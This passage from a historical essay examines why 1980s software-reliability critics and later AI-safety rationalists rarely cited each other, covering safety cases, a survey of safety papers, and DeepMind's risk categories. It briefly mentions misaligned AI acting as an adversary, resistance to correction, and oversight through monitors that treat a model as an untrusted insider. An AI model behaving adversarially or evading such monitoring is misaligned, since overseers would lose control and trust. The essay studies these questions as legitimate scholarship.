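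Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, examined the AI companies' plans in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). Rushby came from the laboratory at SRI International where Neumann worked, and Bloomfield from the London centre where Littlewood and Strigini studied how much testing can prove. They approved of structured arguments for safety but worried that developers defined the system too narrowly, said too little about how much risk was tolerable, and lacked theories for predicting an AI's behaviour.

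They also pointed out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems do, and that using more of the everyday methods does not make them rigorous enough. If an AI model refuses 3,000 typical dangerous requests in a row, its developer can be 95% confident that it will comply with fewer than one in 1,000, but showing the same for one in a billion would take about 3 billion refusals. Butler and Finelli had described the same problem, which these engineers had inherited directly.

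### Safety research beyond the rationalists

None of this shows how most AI safety researchers see their field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) attempted a survey in *AI Safety for Everyone*. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms such as "machine learning" with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They kept 383 after removing papers that were off the subject, had no clear interest in safety or applied only to one narrow use.

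They then sorted the papers by the risks they addressed, counting a paper more than once if it addressed several:

| Risk | Papers |
|---|---|
| Noisy or unusual data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 |
| Misspecified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control, including misaligned goals | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration while learning | 54 |
| Deliberate attacks | 49 |
| Conditions that change over time | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour, including resistance to correction | 20 |

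The rationalists' main concerns fall mostly under lack of control and undesirable behaviour, which together make up about 16% of the total. Noisy data and changing conditions, which are closer to the reliability critics' concerns, make up about a third. Only seven of the 383 papers were mainly about testing AI in the real world. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that treating it as a project to prevent extinction may exclude people who approach safety differently.

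The counts support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The search favoured engineering. The word "robust" brings in many papers on classifying untidy data, whose methods come largely from statistics. The indexes also leave out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the rationalists' work appears, an omission Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged. They also compared the papers' subjects, not their citations. A paper on making a classifier ignore bad data resembles reliability engineering, but its authors may never have read any work in that field.

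Their own references do include three works by Leveson and three by Dobbe, some of them co-written. Leveson's all date from after 2000, when she was writing about safety in general, and one is about pharmaceuticals.

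## Why the two groups rarely cited each other

Authors can fail to cite each other for no particular reason. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cited so little old work from any field that it could easily have left out Parnas and Borning by chance. Their absence is more surprising when an author was looking for predecessors, as Yudkowsky was in 2006, or writing about a problem that one of the critics had already described.

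If the two groups rarely cited each other because they framed the danger differently, some authors who knew the other group's work should have said they left it out because it concerned a different danger. But other causes would also explain the lack of citations. The critics may have doubted that AI would ever be powerful enough to worry about, or may have moved on to other subjects before the rationalists began. The rationalists may have had little interest in nuclear weapons or in the politics of people who campaigned against them. They may also have thought that arguments about handwritten programs did not apply to trained ones.

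### Authors who said the dangers were different

The clearest statement from the AI side comes from Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divided the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those that arise when many people and systems interact and no single one is at fault). They defined a misaligned AI system as one that knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, and a mistake as harm a system causes without knowing that it will. An AI running a power grid would make a mistake, for example, if it burned out a transmission line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. They gave the main cause of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary" and the main cause of mistakes as "Real world is complex".

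By these definitions, a warning system that took the moon for a missile attack would have made a mistake, and so would a program with one of Parnas's bugs. Neither machine knows that it is doing harm, so the definitions do not distinguish a bug from a specification error, a difference that mattered greatly to Smith.

Shah and colleagues left mistakes out of the rest of their paper. They argued that when there is no adversary, testing and other standard safety engineering methods can greatly reduce the risk, as they have for human mistakes. They expected mistakes to be much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, but acknowledged that this was partly because they counted only significant harm to humanity as severe.

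Rohin Shah, the lead author, had summarized Leveson's book for alignment researchers five years earlier. So he knew safety engineering well, and his paper set aside that field's usual subject for the reason we would expect if the framing explanation were right. This is probably the best evidence for that explanation.

However, Shah and colleagues also said that engineers already know how to deal with mistakes, which the reliability critics had denied for systems that nobody can test before a war. Shah and colleagues partly agree with the critics. They recommend making AI more capable, checking its actions with a separate safeguard, releasing it in stages, and not using it at all where the stakes are extreme. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had given that last piece of advice in a 1984 article on military AI, which Finn and DuPont quote. They argued against using AI "for decision-making in situations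 of potentially devastating consequence". It is therefore most reasonable to leave mistakes out of a paper on severe harm if people follow the critics' advice.

A paper from 2025 also can't show why Yudkowsky left the critics out in 2006. The nearest thing to a stated reason from that period is Bostrom's 2003 remark that superintelligence raised "quite distinct" ethical issues. This remark fits the framing explanation but doesn't show that Bostrom had read Parnas or Borning and decided against them.

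On the other side, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas's (2018) slides for a talk in Montreal, listed the fears then in the news: that AI would make people superfluous, that robots would fight wars without morality, and that authoritarian governments would use AI against their own people. Parnas then wrote, "My concerns are very different." He thought AI techniques would make software even less trustworthy than it already was, and he ended by advising his audience to "Fear sloppiness, not power."

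Parnas had to repeat the point in the ACM's magazine. A reader, Uri Kartoun, had taken *The real risks of artificial intelligence* (Parnas, 2017) to mean that Parnas feared AI would make people superfluous. In a reply printed below Kartoun's letter, *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Parnas said he had only mentioned other people's fear and did not share it.

Parnas rejected the popular version of AI danger, and none of the fears he listed quite matches the rationalists'. A machine that makes people superfluous may be doing exactly what its owners want, and when a government uses AI to oppress people, the wrong goal is the government's own. His slides don't discuss a capable machine that pursues a goal nobody intended.

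Parnas's comments on machine learning and rules of thumb suggest why he might have found the idea of misaligned optimization foreign. He compared machine learning with hill-climbing, a search that repeatedly takes whichever small step improves the score, and warned that it may miss the highest peak. The rationalists worry about a machine that reaches the peak when the score measures the wrong thing. Parnas also thought a program could safely use a rule of thumb to choose among answers that all meet its specification. This is safe only if none of those answers is harmful. If one is, an optimizer may choose it.

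### What the critics expected of AI

The critics might have ignored the rationalists because they didn't believe in powerful AI. Some computer scientists did object on these grounds. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) wrote in the ACM's magazine that people who warn of serious dangers from AI tacitly rely on the idea of a technological singularity. Anyone who thinks the singularity is a fantasy would then have little reason to read the rationalists' work.

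The reliability critics were also sceptical, but about something narrower. Parnas distinguished two meanings of "AI" in the essay on the subject that he sent with his resignation in 1985. One was any use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but it used ordinary scientific methods fitted to each problem, so he found no special technique in it that could be applied to the missile shield.

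In the other sense, AI means writing programs from the rules of thumb that human experts say they use. Parnas trusted these programs even less than badly structured ordinary ones. People who praised them always seemed to cite the same success, a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, and he had read that it had become very hard to maintain. Some of the shield's tasks also had no human experts for programmers to copy. He doubted, for example, that anybody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. He concluded that AI only superficially resembles intelligence.

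Parnas argued that AI could not make the shield trustworthy, not that AI would always be weak. In 2018, after three decades of progress, he judged machine learning much as he had judged handwritten rules in 1985, because it too might fail in unusual situations. This suggests that doubts about AI's power were not his main reason for ignoring the rationalists. He even wrote on a slide that "Programs that almost always work can be the most dangerous." He did not explain why there, but presumably people stop checking a program that seldom fails. On that view, better AI is more of a worry, though not for the rationalists' reasons.

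Smith's best-known remark about AI also seems at first to support the capability explanation. Smith wrote that the AI of 1985 was about as far from human levels of responsibility "as mosquitos are from flying to the moon". He pointed out that people sometimes act responsibly without knowing what enables them to, and that people who have a skill can't always describe it to a programmer.

But Smith was writing about judgment, not power. Like him, the rationalists doubt that judgment will develop automatically as machines improve. Bostrom argued that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal, however pointless or harmful. A machine that planned brilliantly but was no closer to responsibility than the AI of 1985 would be just what the rationalists feared. They could have quoted Smith's remark to support their case.

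Doubts about capability also explain only why the critics ignored the rationalists. The rationalists expected AI to become powerful, so they had no such reason to ignore the critics. They might have thought that people who expected software to fail had little to teach them about software that succeeds, but that would be the framing explanation again. The two explanations are hard to separate even for the critics, because someone who expects machines to stay clumsy will naturally look for danger in their mistakes.

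### How CPSR changed its subject

CPSR, the organization most likely to have answered Yudkowsky, had turned to other work by the time he founded his institute in 2000. According to Finn and DuPont, its leaders could not agree at the end of the Cold War whether to keep working on reliability, take up many subjects or close the organization. Foundation grants had dried up, and Eric Roberts, then CPSR's secretary, called 1989 its most serious financial crisis since the founding. It had also become much harder to win support for a campaign against accidental nuclear war. In 1991 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe, to 17 minutes before midnight, the farthest from midnight it has ever been.

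In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new and well-funded group that campaigned for freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000, the largest donation CPSR had ever received. The money could be spent only on work on online civil liberties, a subject that had interested few members before. Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director, said the group had come to the subject by accident in the mid-1980s, when he and Ornstein were looking for more varied articles for the newsletter. The newsletter issue after the one announcing the donation contained almost nothing about CPSR's usual subjects.

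Some of the founders objected. Before a leadership meeting in February 1991, Terry Winograd, a former president, wrote that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work, and that it had little to do with what he knew as a computer scientist. Ornstein agreed that the members' expertise did not qualify them for it. Suchman suggested that some called the group's change "development" and others called it "drift". Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on reliability, since critical systems still relied on computers regardless of the political changes in Moscow. But by 1991 CPSR had lost about a third of its paying members, and it never recovered.

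This explains well why CPSR never replied to the rationalists, but it is less helpful for Parnas, Smith, Leveson and Neumann, who all kept publishing. It also doesn't explain why the rationalists rarely cited the critics, whose papers were still in libraries when the campaign was no longer active.

Separate circles better explain why the rationalists rarely cited the other group. They met on transhumanist mailing lists, wrote for one another's websites and had mostly never worked on critical software. Parnas described similar habits in AI research, which he called a "clique" whose members read, write and meet only among themselves, don't know what outsiders have discovered, and use a vocabulary that outsiders can't follow. He had met a vision researcher, for example, who was unaware of progress in signal processing. He made the same complaint about computer science as a whole. His description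 wasn't about the rationalists, but it fits Yudkowsky's search for earlier work on "Friendly AI", a term missile engineers would not have used.

Framing can't have been the obstacle to citation in one case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* credited machine learning researchers with the idea of contracts, which Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer, had made famous in the 1980s. The machine learning researchers didn't object to the older work and may have learned of it from colleagues.

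The two groups were less separate by 2015. That October, the ACM's magazine, which had reprinted Parnas's essays on the missile shield in 1985, ran an article on AI risks by two leading AI researchers. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) suggested that an AI system might need a second process to watch it, check that its behaviour matched "the core intentions of the designer", and intervene or raise an alarm if it did not. They pointed out that verification researchers were already exploring such designs. Parnas's own essay on AI appeared in the same magazine two years later. A critic who still read the profession's main magazine could hardly have missed the subject, so separate circles are a poor explanation for the critics' later silence.

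### Nuclear weapons and politics

The two groups had enough interests in common for one to have noticed the other, although the critics wrote about nuclear command systems and the rationalists wrote about machines that did not yet exist. CPSR had opposed AI in weapons since the early 1980s. The rationalists cared about nuclear war, and Bostrom's 2002 list ranked it as a more likely cause of extinction than a badly programmed superintelligence.

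The difference in subject may still have made the critics' arguments easy to miss, because most of them appeared in papers about particular military projects. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* begins with a general account of why software fails, but a reader in 2006 would not have expected that from the title, and people had less reason to open the paper once the project had ended.

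The role of politics is harder to judge. Computer scientists had argued since the Vietnam War about whether their professional societies should condemn military uses of computing. Kennedy (2025), in *The Boundaries of Responsibility*, describes a public statement that computer scientists issued in 1984, after official studies had raised fears that computer failures would cause widespread havoc. They meant the statement to restore confidence in computers and to define the profession's duties. In it, they rejected the calls to take political positions and adopted a narrower view of harm.

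Parnas kept to similar limits, writing that he had not based his conclusions on political judgments. Other critics were more openly political. When Winograd proposed splitting CPSR in two in 1991, he called one half a "left-wing computer-professional community". Many people on the transhumanist lists were libertarians and might not have felt at home in that community. That is only a guess, and none of the rationalist works discussed so far gives politics as a reason for ignoring anyone. If politics had been the main obstacle, the rationalists might also have cited Parnas more readily than CPSR's activists, but the three reference lists contain neither.

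### Handwritten programs and trained ones

The critics studied programs that people had written line by line. Current AI models learn from data, and nobody writes down the rules they follow. Someone who works on trained models might reasonably think that advice about structuring code or proving it correct no longer applies.

This can't explain the early years. Yudkowsky's 2004 and 2006 essays were still largely about the code programmers might write, yet the 2006 reference list includes none of the critics.

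Technique became a better explanation later, when researchers began to give it as a reason. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave technique as a reason to doubt formal verification, and Shah gave it in 2020 as a reason to doubt Leveson's methods. In 2025, his team's reason concerned framing. The two reasons are compatible, but the difference shows that it is risky to infer an author's reasons from a single paper.

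Parnas saw no important difference between the techniques. He described machine learning as a restricted form of statistical classification, dating back at least to a machine built in 1960 that won at matching pennies by remembering its opponent's past choices. He thought programmers used it to avoid analysing a problem properly.

The line between the techniques has also blurred now that trained models write ordinary programs. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) identifies two obstacles to programming this way, which are that models make things up and that people find it hard to specify what they want. He regards writing instructions for a model as a form of requirements engineering, which he calls one of the toughest parts of his field, and he recommends combining AI with formal specifications and proofs. Meyer is concerned with incorrect programs, not with machines that pursue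 goals of their own. But he is a software engineer of the critics' generation, and he readily recognized specifying goals for an AI as a problem his field had worked on for decades.

### Critics who had already asked about intent

The most serious objection to the framing explanation is that Smith and Borning had already asked whether a machine that does what people told it to do is doing what they should have wanted. Parnas also wrote, in his essay on program verification, that even if someone produced a formal specification for the shield, it "might be wrong or incomplete". If the rationalists ignored the critics for writing only about programs that break their specifications, they should have made an exception for Smith, whose whole paper was about programs that meet them. But none of the three reference lists includes Smith or the others. A difference in framing can't explain Smith's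 omission, because he had described so much of the rationalists' own problem. Most likely, they had never come across his paper.

The best explanation is that Smith and the rationalists wanted to do different things about the problem. Smith thought that nothing reasoning from a partial picture of the world, human or machine, could be sure of acting correctly. He wrote that we should be uneasy about a computer that could decide within seconds to annihilate Europe, and also about a person who had to decide that quickly. So he wanted negotiators to slow the weapons down. Yudkowsky started from a similar question, what people would want if they knew more, and looked for a procedure a machine could follow to answer it. Someone designing such a procedure would find a clear statement of the difficulty in Smith's paper but no method for overcoming it.

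This reply is somewhat convincing, since people look for work they can build on. But if it is right, part of the original explanation is wrong, because the groups differed about the remedy and not about the danger. It also doesn't fully explain the missing citations, because researchers often cite whoever first described a problem, even if they think the proposed answer was useless.

The two groups' remedies have also become more similar. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international agreement to stop the development of more powerful AI, which is closer to Smith's arms treaties than to the program Yudkowsky hoped in 2004 to write. If the groups rarely cited each other because their remedies differed, the rationalists now have more reason to read Smith.

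### When AI researchers turned to safety engineering

MIRI was already interviewing experts on reliable software in 2013, when it was as worried about misaligned machines as ever. This is evidence against the idea that framing kept the groups apart, because in that case we would expect AI researchers to start borrowing from safety engineering only after they had changed their view of the danger.

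In January 2015, a large group of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for research on the effects of AI on society. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote an accompanying research agenda, which distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Software engineers had used almost the same pair of questions since at least 1984 to separate bugs from specification errors. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark treated both verification and validity as part of AI safety, and their concern about wrong goals did not stop them from borrowing the older field's terms.

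AI companies began to adopt safety cases about nine years later. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Developers now had to persuade customers and governments that particular products were safe enough to use, and safety cases were how the nuclear and oil industries already made that argument. The framing had not obviously changed. Shah and colleagues explained how their methods could contribute to safety cases, but they put mistakes out of scope in the same paper.

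Products and regulation probably did more than any change of framing to bring about the later borrowing. This is an inference from dates, and the field was also growing quickly, so some newcomers might have turned to safety engineering anyway. But commercial and regulatory pressure would also explain what AI researchers borrowed. A company that has to defend a new model needs a working method and has little use for a forty-year-old argument about missile defence, which may be why they adopted safety cases and Leveson's later methods but not the critics' papers from the 1980s.

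The way misalignment researchers framed the problem may have influenced where they looked for help. Shah and colleagues drew heavily on computer security for ways to protect against a misaligned model. They proposed treating the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for someone else, by restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Security specialists have always assumed an intelligent opponent, so a researcher who thinks of a misaligned AI as an adversary will naturally turn to them before turning to people who study hardware failures and design oversights.
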